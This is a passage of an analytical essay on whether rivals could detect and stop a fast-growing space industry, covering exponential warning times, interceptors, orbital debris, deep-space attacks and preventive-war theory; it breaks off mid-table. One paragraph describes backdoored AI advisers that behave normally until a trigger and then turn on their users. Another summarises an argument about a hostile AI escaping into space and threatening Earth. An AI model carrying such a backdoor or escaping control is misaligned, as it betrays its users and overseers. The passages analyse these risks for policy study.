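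For the 500-tonne probe with yearly doubling, during the first 12 of the 19 years the industry has less than 1% of the power it needs. It overtakes humanity's present power use only in the fifteenth year. A government that reacted to absolute size might therefore ignore the industry for most of the warning time, even with excellent measurements.

If the power doubles steadily, a rival that expects it to grow by a fixed amount each year will greatly overestimate the warning time. If the rival saw the power rise from one gigawatt to two in a year and expected one more gigawatt each year, it would predict a first launch in about 440,000 years. To see the danger, the rival has to plot the power on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line.

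The same effect makes a partly built swarm look less advanced than it is. Stone estimates that a builder with 0.1% of a full Dyson swarm is at least 80% of the way to completing it. That is about right if the swarm doubles steadily from one square kilometre, since only ten of the roughly 55 doublings come after the 0.1% mark.

No particular year stands out as the time for a rival to act. If the industry doubles every year, its owner can truthfully say each year that the growth rate has not changed. Another year of data would make the forecast more reliable, which seems to strengthen the case for waiting, but waiting that year would also double the size of whatever the rival had to stop or match.

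### What it costs to catch up

A rival could start its own industry instead of stopping the builder. If both grow at the same rate and the builder has already grown tenfold, for example, the rival must invest ten times the builder's original sum to match it.

In Stone's example, a swarm that starts at $500 million grows to 80 times its original size after four years and 150 times after five, so the cost of matching it rises to $40 billion and then $75 billion. The doubling time is about seven and a half months over the first four years and about 13 months in the fifth, so the growth is not steadily exponential. If the earlier rate had continued, the swarm would have been about 240 times its original size after five years, and matching it would have cost about $120 billion.

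Even these sums are too low if the rival needs time to spend the money. Stone doubts that anyone could build and launch $40 billion of collectors quickly enough, and thinks catching up might be impossible. If the leader doubles every year and the rival takes two years to get its equipment into space, the rival has to buy four times as much as it would have needed on the day it decided to catch up.

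Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a larger gap in the June 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. If a state's robotic industry doubles 12 times in a year, it ends the year 4,096 times larger. Shulman suggests that the leader's machines could already be on the Moon and all the asteroids by the time the other powers have the same robots. The leader's industry would be so much larger that the others could not remove the machines by force, and the leader would keep the resources even after everyone had the same technology.

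The critic who doubts that rivals would leave a one-year gap compares it to the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. A century of growth at 3% a year is a little over four doublings, so the comparison fits an industry that doubles about every three months.

A rival would lose so much by waiting that there is good reason to doubt it would knowingly do nothing. This is a weaker reason to think that no gap would open, since the rival might not have the same robots yet, or might have no rockets to launch them. Stone replied that a country behind on Earth could also invest so much in space that others would refuse to match it, because doing so would damage their own economies and security. In that case, the rivals would have seen the gap opening and chosen not to close it.

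### The delays before a rival could act

Confirmation takes longest when the rival has to wait to observe again. The Sun's glare can hide an object in the asteroid belt for about five months. To show that growth is exponential, the rival also needs several measurements spread over at least one or two doublings. This part of the delay shortens as growth speeds up, provided the telescopes can observe often enough.

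Governments have taken from days to many months to decide whether to attack. In October 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba six days after learning that Soviet missiles were there. Israel obtained photographs of a secret Syrian reactor in March 2007 and bombed it that September. Both governments were dealing with a familiar weapon close to home. Governments might argue for much longer about an unfamiliar industry tens of millions of kilometres away that has a plausible commercial purpose.

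New rules take even longer. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that governments that want the option to regulate advanced AI would have to set up ways to track its hardware years in advance, because negotiations could not keep pace once capabilities doubled every few months. Shulman also compares holding elections every four or five years during such growth to holding only one for the whole Industrial Revolution, with a British prime minister elected in 1800 still in office today. An industry that doubled every month without reaching a limit could grow from one gigawatt to almost a thousandth of the Sun's output within one four-year term.

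Distance delays signals by minutes but spacecraft by months. Light takes between about four and 12 minutes to travel between the Earth and Mercury. A spacecraft on the lowest-energy path takes about 105 days, and suitable departure dates come about every 116 days. The same kind of flight to an asteroid 2.7 au from the Sun takes about 15 months, and suitable departure dates are also about 15 months apart.

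These times are for a craft that flies past its target or hits it. Stopping is harder, because a craft on the minimum-energy path reaches Mercury at almost 10 kilometres per second relative to the planet. NASA's MESSENGER probe took more than six years to enter orbit there, since it used repeated planetary flybys to save fuel. A more powerful rocket could shorten any of these journeys, but the rival would need to have it ready.

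The table shows how much the target would grow during each delay.

| Delay | Length | Growth if *T* = 1 year | Growth if *T* = 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light from Mercury | 4–12 minutes | Negligible | Negligible |
| Minimum-energy flight to Mercury | 105 days | 1.2 times | 11 times |
| Asteroid site hidden by the Sun's glare | 5 months | 1.3 times | 32 times |
| Confirmation and decision, as with the Syrian reactor | 6 months | 1.4 times | 64 times |
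| Minimum-energy flight to the asteroid belt | 15 months | 2.4 times | 35,000 times |

If a rival needed six months to confirm and decide, and could then leave for Mercury at once, its total delay would be about nine and a half months. With monthly doubling, the rival would arrive about nine months before the first 500-tonne launch, but almost three months too late for the 100-kg replicator. If the site were in the asteroid belt, the rival would also miss the 500-tonne launch, by more than two months. With yearly doubling, it would arrive years early in all these cases.

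A rival facing monthly doubling could save the most time by acting before the alarm. It could station spacecraft near likely sites and agree in advance on what evidence would count and who would decide. Stationing the spacecraft might look like preparation for an attack, and the builder would have its own reasons to worry about it.

### Faster decisions with AI

AI could shorten both confirmation and decision. In the second part of his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman uses the COVID-19 pandemic as his main example. He argues that trustworthy AI advisers could have helped senior officials see what was happening at lower levels, even when local officials had reasons to play it down. The advisers could also have forecast the consequences of delay and identified which rule or committee was holding up a vaccine. Politicians could have cited the advice when making controversial decisions, which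 would have made them less afraid of blame.

Several of these benefits would also apply to a suspected launch programme. An AI system could compare each new observation with thousands of models of innocent and hostile industries, update the estimated doubling time every day, and prepare options before anyone asked for them. It could also warn a government that waiting for another year of data would use up most of the time it had left. Ministers might not listen, especially if the AI's forecast differed greatly from what they could see for themselves.

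The most obvious risk is acting quickly on a false alarm. In the earlier example of a fairly good test, 99 of 108 alarms came from innocent projects, so a system that ordered an attack at the first alarm would mostly attack ordinary companies. By acting months sooner, it would also remove the time in which people might have found the error. If the builder used similar systems, each side's AI could respond to the other's precautions before anyone understood what either was doing.

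A government would also have to know that the system was working for it. Shulman notes that developers can train a model to behave normally until it receives a special signal and then turn against its user, and that such a backdoor is very difficult to find with present methods. If the suspected builder had also supplied the rival's AI, the advice could be worthless when the rival needed it. Even reliable advice might not persuade other states, because they could not easily check the system, and a country with a lead in AI might refuse to hand over the model for inspection. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* counts races for resources in space among the problems that rapid AI progress could bring, and argues more generally that people cannot always leave such problems to future AI systems.

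Governments have less need to take this risk than the speed of AI might suggest. Even an industry that doubles every month grows only about 17% in a week, and a spacecraft would still need months to reach it. Deciding in a week instead of six months could let the spacecraft arrive before the launch rather than after it, but deciding in a second instead of a week would almost never matter. A government could therefore use AI for nearly all the analysis and still give people several days to make the final decision.

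## What a rival could stop, at each stage

A government that decides in time still needs a way to act, and its options change as the programme moves outward. At first the builder depends on a few launch sites at known locations. Later its industry may be spread over hundreds of millions of kilometres, and after an interstellar launch almost nothing can catch the probes. A builder that reached space first could also use many of the same weapons to keep its rivals on Earth. Figures without a named source are again simple calculations.

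### Leaving Earth

A builder has to send machines up by rocket until it can make everything it needs in space. *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) therefore treats launch from Earth as the chokepoint for any expansion into space.

The United States may soon hold most of that chokepoint. Forethought's podcast *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) puts the country's possible share of launch capacity at around 99% once Starship is flying. Parrack and Davidson discuss whether the United States could "pull up the ladder", and how rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to shut others out but hold back from using them.

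A country that wanted to stop an American programme would probably have to act from the ground. Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor*, argue that a surprise first strike would matter less in a space war than the ability to keep launching through a long fight. A state with a hundredth of its opponent's launch capacity would lose such a fight. But it could still strike its opponent's launch sites, which are large, fixed and hard to hide.

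Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse estimate what it would cost a leader to shut others out. Without force, it could fill the best orbits with data centres and claim the best sites on the Moon. This would add $49–73 billion to a follower's costs, or roughly 5–7% of a trillion-dollar programme, which would not deter a serious rival. With force, it could use space-based interceptors, which are satellite weapons that hit rockets soon after liftoff. A system sized for today's fixed launch sites would cost about $150–390 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. The United States is already pursuing a similar system for missile defence, called Golden Dome, at an estimated $1.2 trillion over the same period. Stone and colleagues know of no earlier attempt to price such a lock-out, so nobody has tested their figures against another estimate.

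**How many interceptors a defender needs.** Satellites in low orbit keep circling the Earth, so at any moment most of them are over the wrong place. A defender therefore needs many more interceptors than there are targets. Stein, Lewis and Lair, in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a September 2026 report from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), calculate the number with a method that Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller published in 1990. Their model amounts to

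*N* = 4*mR*² sin *L* / *r*², with *r* = *v*(*t*_burn − *t*_release) + *R*ₚ.

Here *m* is the number of missiles launched together, *R* the Earth's radius, *L* the highest latitude that the system defends, *v* the interceptor's speed and *R*ₚ the radius of the area the missiles come from. To reach the missile, the interceptor has only the missile's burn time, *t*_burn, minus the time the defender takes to detect the launch and release a weapon, *t*_release. The distance *r* is how far the interceptor can fly in that time. Because *N* depends on the square of *r*, a few seconds change *N* by a large amount.

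These are FPRI's results for an interceptor speed of 4 km/s, which its analysts find most feasible, and a release time of 30 seconds.

| Target | Burn time | Interceptors | Initial cost | Replacement cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 fast-burning North Korean missiles (hypothetical) | 100 s | 5,646 | $24 billion | $5 billion |
| 110 Chinese missiles in one field of silos | 190 s | 27,319 | $118 billion | $24 billion |
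| 34 Russian Sarmat missiles | 245 s, plus 100 s to release warheads | 2,646 | $11 billion | $2 billion |

If the release time in the North Korean case rises from 15 to 45 seconds, the number of interceptors needed rises from 3,830 to 9,141. The constellations provide one interceptor for each missile, so a defender that wanted two shots at each missile would need twice as many. About a fifth of the interceptors would fall out of orbit or fail each year. Stein and colleagues assume that each interceptor costs $1.3 million before launch costs, a price they place at the extreme low end. The kill vehicle on one existing American ground-based interceptor costs about $60 million in today's money.

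**Space rockets are easier targets.** The FPRI model covers missiles, but its formula can also give a rough estimate of the interceptors needed against rockets bound for orbit. A typical rocket takes about eight and a half minutes to reach orbit. For a launch site at 41° north, the latitude of China's Jiuquan centre, the formula gives about 29 interceptors per rocket, compared with about 250 for each Chinese missile and 1,400 for each fast-burning North Korean one. A defender would need about 2,900 to cover 100 rockets launched together from one site. These would cost about $12 billion at FPRI's low price, or $180 billion at $60 million each plus launch. The calculation leaves out the long distance a rocket covers as it climbs, but it suggests that a country that can afford even a modest missile defence could afford to threaten space launches.

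The defender would also have to decide very quickly. Stein and colleagues warn that a system automated enough to respond in 15 seconds might attack peaceful space launches by mistake. A state running a missile defence could therefore shoot down a rival's cargo without having decided to block anyone's access to space.

A rival could break through by launching many rockets at once, using up the interceptors with cheap decoys, or attacking the interceptors themselves. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, that put the cost ratio at about 40 to 1 in favour of small ground-launched weapons over undefended interceptors. The anti-satellite missiles that Russia and China have tested probably cost much more than the weapons assumed in the study. Both countries also appear to have developed lasers that can blind satellites, and US officials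 have described a Russian programme to put a nuclear weapon in orbit, which could disable many satellites at once.

Even a very good blockade might let a rocket through, and a single Starship could carry enough machinery to seed a lunar industry, if the NASA estimate is right. If interceptors have a 90% chance of destroying each rocket, they have only a 35% chance of stopping every one of ten rockets. At 99% per rocket, they have a 37% chance of stopping every one of 100. A single cargo would not be decisive, though, because the industry would need years to grow and probably more chips from Earth. In that time, the other side could attack the site or cut off its supplies.

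Stone and colleagues put about a 5% probability on a lock-out that gives the leader complete domination. They think it about 85% likely that growth in space, helped a little by lock-out, gives the first mover a large lead that a well-resourced follower could still close. In the remaining 10%, the balance of power in space follows the one on Earth. These estimates are judgements that depend heavily on whether rivals would risk war on Earth to regain access to space.

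**What states have already built.** China tested part of this technology in October 2026. *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that China fired a projectile from a satellite at a missile launched from Earth, in the first publicly known test of its kind. Nobody has said publicly whether the projectile hit. *New Details On China’s Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* (Altman, 2026) reports that the commander of US forces in the Pacific has confirmed that China used the weapon. The commander's account does not make clear whether the missile was the target or only cover for the test.

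According to Gilbert and colleagues, the United States announced in September that it had weapons in orbit but would not say what kind or how many. In July, *1 private spacecraft intercepts another on Space Force's groundbreaking 'Victus Haze' mission* (Dinner, 2026) described the US Space Force's first tactical intercept of an object in orbit. The exercise set two satellites against each other, and Dinner suggests that physical contact might be the next step. All these systems work close to the Earth, and none could reach a factory in the asteroid belt.

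### Closing the way out with debris

A fragment a few millimetres wide can cripple a spacecraft at orbital speed, so enough debris in low orbit could in theory stop anyone from leaving. In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), Fin Moorhouse estimates how much it would take. The expected number of fatal collisions on the way up is

*E* = *nσvT*,

where *n* is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, *σ* the area the rocket exposes to them, *v* their speed relative to the rocket, and *T* the time it spends among them. Moorhouse assumes 100 square metres and 500 seconds, and works out the present density of dangerous fragments from how often debris disables satellites. The result is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one lost rocket in two million launches. The risk is so small because a departing rocket crosses the debris in minutes, while a satellite stays there for years.

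The risk would rise if collisions produced fragments that caused further collisions, a chain reaction called Kessler syndrome. Moorhouse guesses there is a 25% chance of this by the end of the century. In the pessimistic case, far more satellites than are in orbit today collide and break into pieces between a millimetre and a centimetre wide, which are too small to track but large enough to destroy a rocket. Space then becomes 500,000 times as dangerous for a launch, and *E* rises to 0.25. The chance of getting through is e^(−0.25), or 78%, so each successful launch costs about 28% more. At the top of Moorhouse's range, the danger is ten times greater still, and an operator would need about 12 launches for each success. Keeping satellites working in low orbit would become extremely expensive long before leaving Earth became impossible.

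Moorhouse thinks it would take roughly a million tonnes of debris, in the worst distribution of sizes and heights, to make unshielded launches unfeasible. Everything now in orbit weighs just under 15,000 tonnes. A state deliberately trying to block launches could use less debris by releasing grains a millimetre wide. Moorhouse's formula gives ten expected collisions per launch for about 58,000 tonnes of such grains, and 100 for about 580,000 tonnes. The published figures are 6,000 and 60,000 tonnes because of an error in converting kilograms to tonnes. With ten expected collisions, about one launch in 22,000 would get through.

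But the formula also overstates the mass needed, because it counts only the 1,000 kilometres that the rocket climbs. Fragments crossing the rocket's path at 10 kilometres per second cover 5,000 kilometres in the same 500 seconds. Allowing for this would reduce the required masses to about 12,000 and 120,000 tonnes. SpaceX hopes to lift about a million tonnes a year, so enough launch capacity may exist by the time a rival wants to use it this way.

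Shielding makes the method much weaker. A thin outer sheet, called a Whipple shield, shatters a fast fragment and spreads its energy over a wide area of the wall behind. Moorhouse calculates that less than a centimetre of aluminium would then stop a centimetre-wide fragment, rather than the 4.6 centimetres needed without the outer sheet. Rocket tanks are already about half a centimetre thick. For a rocket the size of SpaceX's Falcon 9, the shield would weigh about 10 tonnes, compared with 75 for plain aluminium. Larger rockets have less surface for their volume, so shielding would add proportionally less weight.

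The mathematics also favours the rocket. If a state doubles the debris, an operator without shields has to square its number of launches per success, but an operator with shields only has to halve the share of fragments that get through. Moorhouse considers a hundredfold improvement in shielding quite achievable, which would reduce 100 expected fatal collisions to one. The main doubt is whether someone could design debris that passes through the outer sheet without breaking up.

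Debris has further drawbacks for a rival trying to stop a builder. It spreads around the whole planet within weeks or months, so it would damage the rival's own satellites and obstruct its own rockets. Grains of the most dangerous size fall out of a 500-kilometre orbit within days to months, so the rival would have to keep replacing them. They also wouldn't affect any industry that had already moved beyond the debris.

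Debris would be more useful to a builder that already had a self-sufficient industry elsewhere and wanted to stop others from following. But other states would see the launches and could destroy the launch sites, or send up their own craft before debris blocked the way. If the builder instead threw sand from the Moon, it would have to pass through the upper atmosphere many times before settling into low orbit. Moorhouse estimates that this would take three to six months and expects nearly all of the sand to miss. In later work, Moorhouse, Stone and Parrack also treat debris as ineffective.

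### Industry in deep space

Once the builder has factories far from the Earth, the outcome of an attack depends on how many it destroys and how quickly the remaining ones can rebuild them. Nobody has fought in deep space, and detailed scenarios can mislead. *Colder War*, an essay that criticises fictional space battles, repeats the economist Robin Hanson's warning that adding detail to a projection does not make it more likely. Simple physics can still show which factors have large effects.

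An attacking craft needs months to arrive, and the defender could see it coming for part of that time. With a telescope as sensitive as Rubin, the defender could detect a ten-metre craft approaching at 10 kilometres per second about a month before it arrived. At that speed, the warning would be about three days for a one-metre craft and eight hours for a ten-centimetre pellet. These estimates assume that the defender is looking in the right direction and is about as far from the Sun as the Earth is.

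Warning is useful only to a target that can move or shoot, and a mine on an asteroid cannot move. A collector that changes its speed by one metre per second three days before the expected impact will be about 260 kilometres from its predicted position when an unguided pellet arrives.

**Energy.** An industry with gigawatts of power could also defend itself with lasers. At 10,000 kilometres, a laser with a ten-metre mirror can focus on a spot one or two metres wide. With one gigawatt of light, it could in principle vaporise a tonne of metal in 10 to 20 seconds, while an attacker travelling at 10 kilometres per second would take about 17 minutes to cover that distance. The attacker could respond with many small projectiles instead of a few large ones, but would need more of them if the builder had more power.

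Large mirrors, thin collectors and long launch tracks have little protection against fast projectiles. At 10 kilometres per second, each kilogram of a projectile carries as much energy as 12 kilograms of TNT. Military planners often think space favours the attacker for similar reasons. In *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas describe offence as having a "perceived" advantage there, and complain that planners often speak of the benefits of moving first without explaining what they mean.

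Some fragile structures can keep working after they are damaged. Moorhouse notes that debris can punch a clean hole in a solar panel and leave the rest of the satellite working. A swarm of separate collectors could lose thousands and still produce nearly as much power. A coilgun more than a million kilometres long is much more vulnerable, because one gap in the track could disable it until someone repaired it. Damage to a laser's control system or energy store could disable the laser in the same way. A rival that fears the launch therefore has better targets than one that fears the industry behind it. Destroying the launcher could delay the probes, but the builder would still have the factories that made the launcher.

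**Dispersal and regrowth.** If an attack destroys a fraction *f* of an industry that doubles every *T* years, and the survivors grow as fast as before, the attack sets the builder back by

*T* × log₂[1/(1 − *f*)].

| Share destroyed | Doublings lost | Delay if *T* = 1 year | Delay if *T* = 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1 year | 1 month |
| 90% | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 3.3 months |
| 99% | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 6.6 months |
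| 99.9% | 10.0 | 10 years | 10 months |

A successful attack would delay an industry that doubles yearly long enough for a rival to attack again, but probably not one that doubles monthly. Good departure dates for the asteroid belt are so far apart that an industry there, growing at the monthly rate, could lose 99.99% of its capacity to each attack and still be larger when the next one arrived than it was before the previous one.

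The delay could be much longer if the attack destroyed something the survivors could not make. An industry that still needed chips from Earth would stop growing when its stock ran out, and a rival could cut off the supply without attacking any asteroids. Attacks on deep-space industry are therefore most likely to work while it has few sites and still depends on Earth, which is also when its purpose is hardest to recognise.

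**Whether Earth or space has the advantage.** Participants in an online exchange about conflict between superintelligent AI systems argue both sides. The opening argument assumes that the friendly systems answer to governments, companies or police forces with no mandate to settle space. A hostile AI that escaped into space could then build a laser with a beam wider than the Earth, or direct a large asteroid at the planet, and nobody on the ground could defend against either. The defenders would therefore have to control enough resources to defeat any weapon that someone could make from the rest.

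A commenter replied that things in space are very hard to defend, since tiny pieces of debris can destroy a satellite. The commenter argued that a laser that large would be thin, and that an AI on Earth could wreck it with a projectile that cost far less. The commenter therefore expected Earth to have the advantage at first but lose it later, because a Dyson swarm could supply vastly more energy than anything on the ground. The first writer tended to agree, but thought the conclusion still held, since a hostile AI could gather its resources further out.

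The two positions are compatible because they describe different stages. A beam as wide as the Earth and as strong as ordinary sunlight would need about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, which is about 13 doublings above humanity's present power use. An industry between those two levels would be larger than Earth's present economy but would not yet have the weapon in the opening argument. The gap could be shorter, because a narrower beam or a diverted asteroid would need much less power.

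The projectile argument is strongest against one huge structure near Earth and much weaker against factories on a thousand asteroids. It also assumes that Earth can still launch, an ability that an opponent with interceptors might already have taken away. Stone and colleagues add that heat will eventually limit industry on the ground, while collectors in some orbits receive five to seven times as much usable sunlight per square metre. A comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes a related economic argument that, if growth keeps accelerating, an actor that starts with more than half of all resources and does not trade will gain an ever larger share. A rival that was still ahead on Earth could lose its military advantage well before the builder finished a swarm.

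### After the launch

A rival could still stop a long launch campaign after the first flash by destroying the launcher. If it did so halfway through a month of launches, half the probes would never leave, but those already launched would continue.

To catch them, the rival would need a faster craft. Suppose that a probe leaves at speed *v*₁ and a chaser follows after a delay *D* at a higher speed *v*₂. After *t* years, the probe has travelled *v*₁*t* and the chaser *v*₂(*t* − *D*). Setting the two equal gives

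*t* = *Dv*₂/(*v*₂ − *v*₁),

and multiplying by *v*₁ gives the distance at which the chaser draws level:

*x* = *Dv*₁*v*₂/(*v*₂ − *v*₁).

With speeds as fractions of the speed of light and the delay in years, *x* is in light years. If a probe travels at 0.5*c* and a chaser leaves one year later at 0.8*c*, the chaser passes the probe at 0.4/0.3, or about 1.3 light years, about two years and eight months after the first launch. A chaser at 0.6*c* would need three light years to catch up. If the 0.8*c* chaser left ten years after the probe, it would pass the probe at about 13 light years, far beyond the nearest stars.

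How long a rival can wait depends on the destination. To reach a star at distance *X* first, it must leave within *X*(1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) years of the first launch, where *v*₁ is the first probe's speed and *v*₂ is the rival's. For Proxima Centauri, this gives the 0.8*c* chaser about three years against a probe at 0.5*c*, and about 87 years against the small starlight-braked craft, which travels at 0.046*c*. A rival therefore has the most time to overtake the programme it is least likely to notice.

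The chaser could overtake the probe without stopping it. Seen from the probe, the 0.8*c* chaser goes by at half the speed of light. (Speeds do not simply subtract this close to the speed of light; the result is 0.3/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5.) If the chaser's sensors found the probe 100,000 kilometres ahead, it would have about two-thirds of a second to adjust its course. A collision would certainly stop the probe, since one gram at that speed carries as much energy as about 3,300 tonnes of TNT. But the probe would be hard to hit because it is small, cold, dark and more than a light year from home.

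An error of a billionth of a radian in the probe's estimated direction would put the chaser about 12,600 kilometres off target at 1.3 light years, roughly the width of the Earth. The probe could also change its sideways speed by one metre per second after launch, which would put it 84,000 kilometres from its expected position when the chaser arrived. To cover a circle of that radius with one microgram grain per square metre, the rival would need about 22,000 tonnes of dust. Accelerating the dust to 0.8*c* would take more energy than humanity uses in 2,000 years at the present rate, even with a perfectly efficient launcher, and the probe's dust shield might survive the hit.

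Lasers at home would be no more effective at that range. A 200-gigawatt beam from an array 2.7 kilometres across would be thousands of kilometres wide after one light year. It would deliver only about a hundredth of a watt per square metre, just over 1% of the intensity of sunlight at Pluto.

The rival's best remaining option would be to arrive first and defend the star system. This would also take a lot of energy, because a faster craft needs more fuel to slow down. In Armstrong and Sandberg's designs, a fusion probe carrying a 30-gram replicator weighs 15 tonnes at 0.8*c*, compared with about 20 kilograms at 0.5*c* in the earlier table. Launching the faster probe would take about 3,200 times as much energy, or nearly three years of humanity's present use. Each probe would protect only one star system, so a rival facing launches to thousands of stars would need thousands of them.

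The table lists the options by stage. The ratings of likely success are judgements, and the times do not include the delay before a government decides to act.

| Stage | Means of stopping it | Time needed | Likely success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets or a laser array on the ground | Strikes, sabotage or hacking | Hours to weeks | High against known sites, though the builder could rebuild |
| Rockets climbing to orbit | Space-based interceptors | Years to deploy, minutes to use | High against a few rockets, much lower against many at once or if the other side attacks the interceptors |
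| Passage through low orbit | Deliberate debris | Months or years of launches, then constant replacement | Low against shielded rockets |
| First factories on the Moon or an asteroid | Cutting off supplies, or armed spacecraft | Days to the Moon, about 15 months to the middle of the asteroid belt | Moderate to high while the factories need parts from Earth |
| Self-sufficient industry on many asteroids | Repeated attacks | About 15 months for each flight | Low, and close to zero if the industry doubles every month |
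| Launch array in deep space | An attack on its track, optics or energy store | Months, unless weapons are already nearby | Moderate, but it only delays the launch |
| Probes in flight | Collision with a faster craft | Years | Very low |
| Arrival at another star | A faster craft that lands first and defends the system | Years to decades for the nearest stars | Possible against slow probes to a few stars, very low against a large launch |

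## Deciding between deterrence, a strike and restraint

Because attacks on a space industry work best early, a rival may have to choose while the builder's purpose is still uncertain. It could attack, threaten to attack later, or hold back and accept some risk. The theory of preventive war, which political scientists developed for states on Earth, also helps in comparing these choices. Figures without a named source are simple calculations.

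### Preemptive and preventive strikes

A state makes a preemptive strike because it believes the other side is about to act, and a preventive strike to stop a slower shift in power before it is complete. Bombing a launch array hours before it fires would be preemptive, while bombing an asteroid mine ten years earlier, because it might one day power a launch array, would be preventive. Many lawyers accept a strike against an imminent attack as self-defence, but few accept a preventive one. Preparing to fire a launch array at another star is not an imminent attack on anyone, so even a preemptive strike on it would lack the usual legal defence.

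The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), illustrates preemption with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot first. Suppose that side A wins a war with probability *p*_f if it attacks first and *p*_s if the other side does. No peaceful settlement is stable if

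*p*_f − *p*_s > *C*_A + *C*_B,

where *C*_A and *C*_B are the two sides' costs of war as shares of the value in dispute. If A would win 80% of the time by striking first and 30% after being struck, peace is unstable once the combined costs fall below half of that value.

Thin collectors and long launch tracks break easily, so if each side kept armed spacecraft near the other's sites, whoever fired first might win. A rival that stationed spacecraft there in advance to save time would make a surprise attack more attractive to both sides. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage causes many wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such an advantage more often makes other disputes harder to settle.

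### Why a foreseen shift in power can cause war

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so there is always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that they may still fight because a side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later (a commitment problem). This can happen even if each side understands the other's motives perfectly.

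In Fearon's model, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. In 1914, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, where it could threaten the stability of Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised to hold back, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, but that it was not the war's only cause. Similarly, the owner of a Dyson swarm might never attack the Earth, but it could demand better terms in every later dispute, and its rivals would have to accept them.

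Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the shift must be. Suppose that war destroys a fraction *d* of everything in dispute and the winner takes the rest. If the builder's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, and both sides care almost as much about the future as the present, the rival prefers to fight now when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

A rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough if war would destroy a fifth of the value, but no rise is enough if war would destroy half.

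The speed of growth matters because a slow builder has many years in which to compensate its rival. Suppose the builder's chance of winning is *p*₀ now and *p*ₖ after *k* years, and both sides value a benefit one year away at δ times the same benefit today. After *k* years, the builder will accept no less than it could expect to win by fighting. The most it can credibly offer the rival is therefore everything until then and the remainder afterwards. Extending Powell's reasoning in this way, the rival prefers war now if, for any *k*,

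δᵏ*p*ₖ − *p*₀ > *d*/(1 − *d*).

The table applies this to a builder that starts with 20% of the two sides' combined industry and grows while the rival does not. It assumes that a side's chance of winning equals its share of the industry and that δ is 0.95.

| Builder's doubling time | The rival prefers war if it would destroy less than |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 43% of the value in dispute |
| 1 year | 33% |
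| 5 years | 10% |

Fast growth therefore makes war attractive even when it would be very destructive. The result also depends on what leaders consider to be in dispute. A nuclear war could destroy most of what people value on Earth while leaving the rest of the galaxy untouched. If leaders cared mainly about the stars, war would destroy little of what they cared about, so *d* would be close to zero and almost any shift would justify a war in this model.

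A sudden jump in power is especially dangerous. Powell considers two states bargaining over territory that includes a mountain pass, where a small concession could greatly improve the other side's military position. A space industry might make a similar jump when it becomes able to make its own chips, and a rival would be most tempted to strike shortly before then.

Powell also describes how war can occur without a shift in power, when a state attacks because removing a threat costs less than deterring it forever. At a discount rate of 5%, the present value of a permanent deterrent that costs 2% of national output a year is 40% of one year's output. If the deterrent had to double every year to keep up with the builder's industry, its total cost would have no limit.

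*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines which conditions make preventive wars likely. According to a version of this research from the think tank RAND, quoted in Import AI, the risk is highest if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable first-mover advantage. If the arguments for the importance of the Sun's energy are right, a race for that energy would meet all these conditions.

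*Peaceful Uncertainty* gives a reason to expect fewer wars than most models predict. Those models assume that states know how much power will shift. If states have to estimate the shift from past and present capabilities, commitment problems still cause wars, but less often. This uncertainty may offer less protection against war when one state's industry doubles steadily, because a rival could underestimate the shift for years and then revise its estimate all at once.

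### When the rival cannot observe the build-up

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state can choose not to make, rather than from economic growth. If its adversary can observe that choice perfectly, the state does not invest, because it expects that doing so would provoke a preventive war, and peace prevails. If the adversary cannot, the state may be tempted to complete the investment in secret. The adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence, much as the United States and its allies did in Iraq in 2003.

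A simple calculation shows how good detection must be to deter a secret programme. Suppose that a builder gains *G* if it finishes unnoticed and loses *S* if the rival notices and attacks, and that the chance of being noticed is *h*. Building in secret pays if

*h* < *G*/(*G* + *S*).

If the gain and the loss are equal, a detection chance above 50% is enough to deter the builder. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance must exceed 90%.

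A launch programme combines both kinds of shift. The collectors may come from ordinary commercial growth, while an interstellar launcher is a separate investment. A threat of attack is better suited to preventing the launcher, because a company could abandon the launcher and keep its business, but might have to give up the business to stop the growth of the collectors.

### A rule for striking

A rival should strike only if the expected loss it avoids is greater than the cost of the war:

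*p* · *q* · *L* > *C*.

Here *p* is the chance that the threat is real, *q* the chance that the strike works, *L* the loss that a successful strike would avoid, and *C* the expected harm from the war, including retaliation. The rival suffers this harm even if the threat is not real. The table compares a strike after one alarm with a strike after three independent alarms, using the probabilities calculated earlier. The other inputs are illustrative, with *L* set at 100.

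| | One alarm | Three alarms |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance that the threat is real | 8% | 88% |
| *q*, chance that the strike works | 60% | 60% |
| *L*, loss avoided | 100 | 100 |
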